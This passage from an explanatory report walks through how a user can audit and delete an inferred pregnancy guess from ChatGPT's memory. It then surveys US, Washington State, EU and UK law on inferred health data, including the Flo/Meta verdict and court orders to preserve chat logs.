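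She begins by exporting her ChatGPT data, which includes her conversations but apparently no longer a list of memory entries. She can copy the memory summary by hand and ask ChatGPT what it remembers about her. Anthropic supplies a prompt that asks another assistant to write out its memory, intended for people switching to Claude. Such answers are not a reliable list of what is stored. Ellis found that Gemini's answers to a similar question were inconsistent and did not always show how much it had remembered. A formal legal request may produce more. ChatGPT therefore supports this step only in part, whereas Claude's exports include its memory.

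Next she lists the entries about her health. A search for "health" would miss most of them, so she looks for medicines, symptoms, sleep, food, drink, clinics and appointments. She also looks for times and places, because her run by the river belongs on the list. She then writes down which statements she made herself. No product does this for her, but *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion agent, recommends that each entry show its source conversation and dates, and that the display separate what users said from what the system concluded.

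To trace entry (d), she asks for a dinner plan and opens Sources under the answer. It might lead her to an April chat in which she asked why she felt so warm and ChatGPT discussed her ring's readings. If Sources lists nothing useful, she can't trace the entry any further. She cannot see which readings the conclusion is based on or which other entries, such as "Prefers alcohol-free drinks", are based on the conclusion, so she has to look for both herself.

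Before deleting anything, Ana needs to check that her test can detect the guess. Xie and colleagues' control version is a good model. She asks for a weekend menu with drinks several times and notes how often the agent leaves out wine. If it never does, she can't use the same question later to check whether the guess is gone. She should avoid the word "pregnant", since a question that contains it could create a new memory. A temporary ChatGPT chat with personalization turned on suits the test because, according to OpenAI, it can use existing memories without creating or updating any.

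She then deletes what is stored, leaving the memory until last because the background process could otherwise rebuild it from the chats. First she disconnects the ring or accepts the risk that ChatGPT will reach the same conclusion again. Next she deletes the April chat and any others on the subject, then the files, and finally the entries in the memory summary and saved memories, including the one about drinks. ChatGPT supports each of these deletions, but she has to do them separately.

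She repeats the menu test a few days later, because changes take time to spread, and again after a month. A few clean answers prove little. If the guess still affected one answer in ten, she would have a 35% chance of noticing nothing in ten tests:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

She would need 29 clean answers in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Even then, she would have tested only ChatGPT's answers. She can't check what remains in OpenAI's logs, and no other hosted product lets users check its logs either.

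Finally, she reviews her skills and connected apps and removes any she doesn't use. ChatGPT can show her which apps are connected, but not whether the recipe app received "avoids alcohol" in a search in May. If it did, she would have to ask the app's developer to delete that information.

### Who should do the checking?

Ana would need most of an evening to audit one entry, and she has five more to check. Few people will do this, given how rarely fitness tracker owners change their privacy settings or disconnect old apps.

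An audit may be most dangerous for the people with the most to lose, because it can leave a record that someone else could find. Ana's list of health entries is now a document on her laptop. A woman who fears her partner might be safer without such a list. Correcting a wrong entry also carries a risk, since Kaneko and colleagues found that users often disclose the right answer when they do so.

Users have to do some of this work only because of how companies build memory. An agent that recorded the source of each entry could delete a fact and its copies together, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this works, at least in a simple system with one layer of summaries. It would be harder with memory synthesis, because the company would have to regenerate its description of the user without the deleted source and pay for the computing. That cost is a reason for companies to keep sources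 attached from the start, but it does little to justify leaving users to look in five places.

Users would still have to check some conclusions themselves, because only Ana knows whether her Mondays are tiring. The agent could reasonably limit its questions to ones like this and ask a few at a time. Once a month, for example, it could show her the conclusions it had drawn since the last review and delete any she did not confirm.

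Outside researchers are better placed to check whether the controls work, and they have used three methods so far. Dash and colleagues, and Zaman and Hoque, collected memories that users donated. Donations show patterns that no single user could see, but this method only works if the company includes memory in its exports. *A Life of Its Own* reviewed published code, which required no personal data, but companies do not publish the code of their hosted assistants. Xie and colleagues planted facts about invented people and then tried to remove those facts.

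That third method would also work on the commercial products. Researchers could open accounts for several hundred invented users and give each one readings from a smart ring and a few chats that hint at something about the user. They could then use the ordinary menus to delete what the agent guessed from this data, and publish how often the guess came back. Nobody would have to donate a private conversation, and the results would help people who never open the memory page.

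## What does the law require?

Ana needed most of an evening to remove one guess by hand. In some places, she could instead send the company a short request, and the law would require it to do most of the removal. Whether she has that right depends on where she lives and which company holds her data. In the United States, those two facts often matter more than how intimate the data is.

### Why HIPAA usually does not apply

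The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies only to health care providers that bill electronically, health insurers, the clearinghouses that process claims, and the "business associates" that handle patient data for any of them. A company that offers an agent directly to consumers is usually none of these.

A medical record can therefore lose its HIPAA protection when it is transferred. Suppose Ana tells her hospital to send her thyroid results to her agent. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains in its guidance that HIPAA no longer protects a record once an app like Ana's agent has received it. The hospital generally may not refuse to send the record, even if it knows that the app shares data for research or stores it unencrypted. If the hospital had supplied the app, HIPAA would cover the developer as a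 business associate. HHS last reviewed this guidance in May 2025, and it applies only where it is consistent with a 2020 court ruling that narrowed patients' right to have records sent to third parties.

A HIPAA contract may not cover an AI system's memory. OpenAI sells versions of ChatGPT to health care organizations under such contracts, but the contracts exclude its newer memory system. That system is off by default in those workspaces, and OpenAI tells customers not to enter protected health information when they use it.

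### Breach notices and broken promises

Outside HIPAA, the main federal regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) applies to companies that keep "personal health records", which are managed mainly for the individual and have the technical capacity to draw information from several sources. The rule treats an online service that tracks medication, vital signs, fertility or sleep as a provider of health care services. When the FTC proposed this definition, it said the rule would also cover health information inferred from purchases or location. The rule seems to cover an agent that combines Ana's chats with her ring's readings.

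A breach under this rule includes any disclosure the user did not authorize, even if nobody broke in. A company that sends health data to an advertiser without permission must therefore notify the users and the FTC, and sometimes the media. But the rule doesn't limit what an agent may remember, and it doesn't give Ana a right to have anything deleted.

It is also unclear how far the rule applies to general-purpose agents. The FTC says it covers only apps that relate to health more than "tangentially". Health in ChatGPT surely does, but an agent that mostly books restaurants and also remembers a user's medication is harder to classify. Two of the five commissioners dissented, arguing that Congress had meant traditional providers such as doctors and hospitals. They asked whether a gas station's loyalty app would fall under the rule once the station stocked pregnancy tests. The rule has so far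 remained in place. In 2026 the FTC withdrew an earlier policy statement on health apps, but its *Rescission of Policy Statement* cites the 2024 rule as one reason the statement was no longer needed.

The first two companies penalized under the rule paid modest amounts. GoodRx, which sells prescription discounts, paid $1.5 million after disclosing users' medications and conditions to advertising platforms such as Facebook and Google. The maker of Premom, an ovulation tracker, paid $100,000 for similar conduct.

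In a larger, ongoing case, the FTC and authorities in California and Utah sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers on 29 July 2026. According to Gardner Law's *FTC Targets Health Data Sharing and Privacy Claims*, they allege that the company gave advertising platforms sensitive health information after saying that patient information would stay private. Five more states joined in November, the FTC (2026) announced. The company calls the claims "baseless", Hughes (2026) reported in *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*, and the allegations remain unproven.

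All three complaints accuse a company of breaking its own promises, so a company that promises little is harder to pursue. But since a 2004 case against the education company Gateway Learning, the FTC has treated it as unfair to apply a weaker privacy policy, without users' consent, to data collected under a stronger one. That principle could matter if a company narrowed its promise about health conversations, as OpenAI did in November, and then applied the new terms to old chats.

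### Washington's law on inferred health data

Washington State's *My Health My Data Act* (2023) comes much closer to regulating what an agent remembers. It protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future health status, including medication, symptoms, vital signs and measurements of bodily functions. Under the act, a company that infers such data also counts as "collecting" it.

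The act also covers health information that a company derives from data with no obvious connection to health. The Washington State Attorney General's Office, in *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (2025), gives the example of a retailer that assigned shoppers a "pregnancy prediction score" based on their purchases. The act protects the score, but it doesn't protect a list of purchases unless the company uses it to infer something about the shopper's health.

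A company may collect health data only with consent for a specified purpose, or to the extent necessary for a service the person requested. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. Sharing the data requires separate consent unless it is necessary for the requested service. Selling the data requires a signed authorization that names the buyer and expires after a year.

Ana could also demand a list of every third party that had received her health data. If she asked the company to delete it, the company would have 45 days, with one possible extension of another 45, and up to six months for backups. It would have to pass her request on to everyone it had shared the data with, and they would have to delete it too. That would include the recipe app that learned in May that she avoids alcohol, if that fact counted as health data. She could sue over violations under the state's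 consumer protection law without waiting for the attorney general to act.

The act's weak point is the word "necessary". The maker of a breakfast planner would struggle to show that the planner needs to know about a pregnancy, but the maker of a personal agent could argue that knowing its user is the service she asked for. The act also leaves out some facts that could put a user in danger. Ana's run by the river is probably not health data, because precise location counts only if it suggests that someone is seeking health care.

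Other states offer some of the same protections. Nevada and Connecticut passed health data rules in 2023, but private citizens cannot sue under them. Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data even with consent, under a law that has applied to companies' handling of data since April 2026. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people who ask what a company knows about them are generally entitled to its internal inferences too. If Ana lives in a state with no such law, she has to rely mainly on the FTC and the company's own promises.

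### The case against Flo and Meta

An instructive trial about body data concerned Flo, a popular app for tracking periods and ovulation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025) describes how users' data reached other companies. Every new user had to complete a survey, which began by asking whether she wanted to get pregnant or only to track her cycle. Flo told users it would keep their health information confidential, but it had built the app with ready-made software components from Meta and Google, which developers use to measure how people use an app. Through these components, both companies received information about users' periods and pregnancies.

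Google and an analytics company called Flurry settled before the trial, and Flo settled during it, leaving Meta as the only defendant. On 1 August 2025, the jury unanimously found that Meta had violated the California Invasion of Privacy Act by eavesdropping on or recording users' communications with the app without their consent. In September, the judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The other three companies settled for a total of $59.5 million, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the law firms that represented the users. In late October 2026 the judge said he would give the settlements final approval, Law360 reported in *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*.

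Meta could owe far more. The users' lawyers asked for $5,000 per class member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025). They estimated that there could be 1.6 million claimants, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). If everyone claimed, that would come to

1,600,000 × $5,000 = $8 billion.

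The judge signaled that he favored the users' plan for handling claims but did not rule on it at that hearing.

The users' eavesdropping claim succeeded, but their claim against Flo under California's medical confidentiality law did not. The judge saw an "insurmountable problem" with the confidentiality claim because the evidence did not show that the app's users were "patients" or that Flo was a "provider of healthcare" as the law then defined them. California has since extended that law to apps for reproductive and sexual health, though a general-purpose agent may still fall outside it.

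The same thing could happen with an agent's add-ons. A developer might add a standard analytics component to a breakfast planner and name one of its events "avoids alcohol", perhaps without thinking of it as health data. A lawsuit is also a slow remedy. The data in the Flo case dates from November 2016 to February 2019, and the verdict came more than six years later.

### What European law asks of an agent

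Whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies depends on the data rather than the type of organization, so it covers AI companies as well as hospitals. Article 9 prohibits processing special-category data, which includes health data, unless one of ten exceptions applies. For a consumer agent, the realistic exception is the user's explicit consent to one or more specified purposes.

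Even with a user's consent, a company must follow the regulation's general principles. One of these principles, purpose limitation, requires the company to collect data for specific purposes and not use it later in ways that are incompatible with them. In 2013, the EU's data protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. Most agents keep memories for "personalization", which is hardly more precise.

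Data minimization limits the company to data that is necessary for the purpose, and storage limitation requires it to stop keeping identifiable data once the purpose no longer needs it. The regulation doesn't specify a time limit in days. In October 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in a case brought by the campaigner Max Schrems that Meta could not target advertising using all the personal data it held, without restrictions on time or type of data. A court might well allow an agent's memory more, since it serves the user more directly than advertising does. Under either principle, though, a company would find it hard to defend keeping everything in case it helps.

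Ana would also have the right to see her data and to have it corrected or erased, and the company would normally have to respond to her requests within a month. If she withdrew her consent to the processing of her health data, the company would have to erase that data unless it had another legal ground for keeping it. It would also have to tell everyone it had shared the data with about the erasure, unless that was impossible or took disproportionate effort.

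The right of access covers some information that the assistants' own menus leave out. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case against the Austrian postal service that people may generally learn exactly who received their data. In a Finnish case that year, it held that a bank customer could find out when and why the bank's staff had consulted his data, though usually not which employees. It is unclear whether a model's retrieval of an entry counts as a consultation that the company must disclose.

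If Ana runs everything on her own hardware for private use, the regulation doesn't apply to her, because it exempts purely personal and household activity. It still applies to an outside model provider that processes her data. A harder problem arises when a company hosts the agent, because the company then holds data about her partner's Crohn's disease, and Ana's consent doesn't count as his.

### Does a guess count as health data?

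The leading case on sensitive inferences, C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. Lithuania published the declarations online with the names of their spouses or partners. A name is not special-category data, but readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name. In August 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that publishing information that allows such a deduction counts as processing special-category data. The court reasoned that a narrower reading would weaken the protection the law is meant to give.

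Later judgments went further. In July 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In October 2024, in *Lindenapotheke*, a case about online pharmacy orders, it ruled that an order for a nonprescription medicine is health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer.

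Under these judgments, Article 9 would still cover entry (d), even though the guess that Ana may be pregnant is probably wrong and her agent's maker might never have intended to detect pregnancies. *Lindenapotheke* also suggests that her question about chest pain could count as health data even if she was asking about her father.

The Court has not said how probable a deduction about health must be to count, and someone could deduce something about health from an alcohol-free grocery order or a light Monday schedule. If nearly every fact about daily life required explicit consent, users would get so many requests that they would probably approve them without reading them. Still, a company that has written "may be pregnant" into memory can't plausibly argue that the deduction is remote.

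Entry (b) is less obvious, since sleep is part of ordinary life. In 2015 the EU's data protection authorities advised that a step count from a single walk is unlikely to be health data if the app cannot combine it with other data. They considered readings more likely to qualify if someone could draw conclusions about a person's health from them. One night's sleep might resemble the single walk. An average of 5 hours and 50 minutes over four weeks, stored with a note about thyroid medicine, is much more likely to be health data.

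The table applies the rules to both entries, assuming that a company hosts the agent.

| | US federal rules | Washington | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b) Sleeps 5 h 50 min a night | Breach rule probably applies | Protected as a measurement of a bodily function | Very probably health data |
| (d) May be pregnant | Breach rule probably applies, although the entry is inferred | Protected, although the entry is inferred | Protected, even if wrong |
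| What the company needs to keep (b) | No specific permission | Consent, or a request that needs it, such as for sleep advice | Explicit consent for a specific purpose |
| What it needs to keep (d) | No specific permission | Consent for that purpose, unless she asked for pregnancy detection | Explicit consent that covers inferring pregnancy |
| Can Ana demand deletion? | No general right | Yes, including copies held by recipients | Yes, in most cases |

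Ana agreed to let the agent read data from her ring for advice about sleep. In Washington and the EU, her consent probably covers the average but not the guess. Existing law already gives her strong grounds to have the guess removed. The right to reasonable inferences that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose would add a duty to justify it in advance.

### Reform in the EU and a warning from the UK

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 largely to data that reveals a sensitive fact directly, which would have reversed much of the Court's case law on inferred data. The published proposal left that change out.

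It does contain a new exception for special-category data that remains in an AI system even though the developer has tried to keep it out. The developer would have to remove such data on finding it or, if removal took disproportionate effort, stop it from appearing in outputs. The exception seems intended for stray facts in training data rather than for a memory that stores health entries on purpose, but companies might try to apply it more broadly. Another proposed change would let companies refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting the requester's data. That could hamper studies that rely on donated data, such as the one by Dash and colleagues.

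The UK kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In January 2026 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published *Agentic AI*, an early assessment of agents rather than formal guidance. *Agentic AI* warns that developers may define purposes too broadly to allow open-ended tasks, and that agents may process more personal information than a task needs or infer special-category data unintentionally. It also identifies the concentration of personal information in personal assistants as a risk. Organizations remain responsible for the agents they develop or deploy, so a company would be responsible if its agent recorded a user's pregnancy when nobody had asked about it.

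### Do Europe's rules shut users out of protection?

The health products that five companies launched in early 2026 were available only in the United States. Christakis sees a paradox in this, because Europeans, who have the strongest data protection law, could not use the most protective version of a chatbot. He traces it to the decision to bundle privacy protections, such as separate memory and a promise not to train on health data, with connections to medical records and wearables. The connections raise the regulatory problems in Europe, under Article 9 of the GDPR, under the rules for medical devices, and probably under the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act.

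The protections raise no such problems. Europeans already ask chatbots about their health, and stronger defaults for those conversations would bring the companies closer to complying with the GDPR. Christakis argues that the companies could have offered a protected mode everywhere and added the data connections where the law allowed. His argument is persuasive and places much of the responsibility on the companies, since European law did not stop them from offering a mode like the sealed one he proposes.

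Christakis's comparison also supports the rules themselves. The products collect data broadly, set vague retention periods and make switching difficult, practices that seem to conflict with the GDPR's principles. He also worries that private companies could draw medical insights from the data they collect without the permits that researchers need to use the EU's planned public system for health data.

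He asked in the spring whether promises made at launch would survive once the companies looked for revenue. By the end of the year, OpenAI had dropped its separate health space and narrowed its promises about training and advertising. European users therefore miss out on less protection than they did in January. They now mainly lack the connection to records and devices, which can have medical value.

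Christakis would let companies test such products in regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials the AI Act already provides for, provided their safeguards can be verified. That seems better than exclusion or a general exemption. It would also let regulators check whether a deleted guess comes back.

### Courts and police

A right to deletion does not cover data that a court has ordered a company to keep. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI no longer had to preserve new chats after that September. If Ana had deleted a conversation about a possible pregnancy that summer, it would have disappeared from her screen, but a copy would have remained in storage.

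The order for millions of logs that Christakis mentions came from the same litigation. In November 2025 the judge told OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers wanted evidence about copyright, not about anyone's health. But removing names may not be enough to hide the identity of someone who has discussed her clinic, her thyroid and where she runs every morning.

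Police in the United States generally need a warrant to get the content of stored messages, and they do obtain such warrants in cases about pregnancy. In Nebraska in 2022, investigators used one to get Facebook messages about abortion pills between a mother and her teenage daughter, and both later went to jail. HIPAA would not necessarily have prevented this, because it allows disclosures to the police under a warrant.

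Washington's act lets companies disclose health data to help investigate conduct that is illegal under Washington or federal law. It does not mention other states' laws, so a company could not rely on this exemption to volunteer Ana's entry to investigators in a state that bans abortion. The company might, however, have to obey a court order from that state.

Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has allowed judicial authorities in one member state to order a service provider in another to preserve electronic evidence or produce it, normally within ten days. A judge must issue or approve any order for the content of messages, and the suspected crime must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The regulation covers services for which storing users' data is a defining feature, which probably includes hosted agents with a lasting memory.
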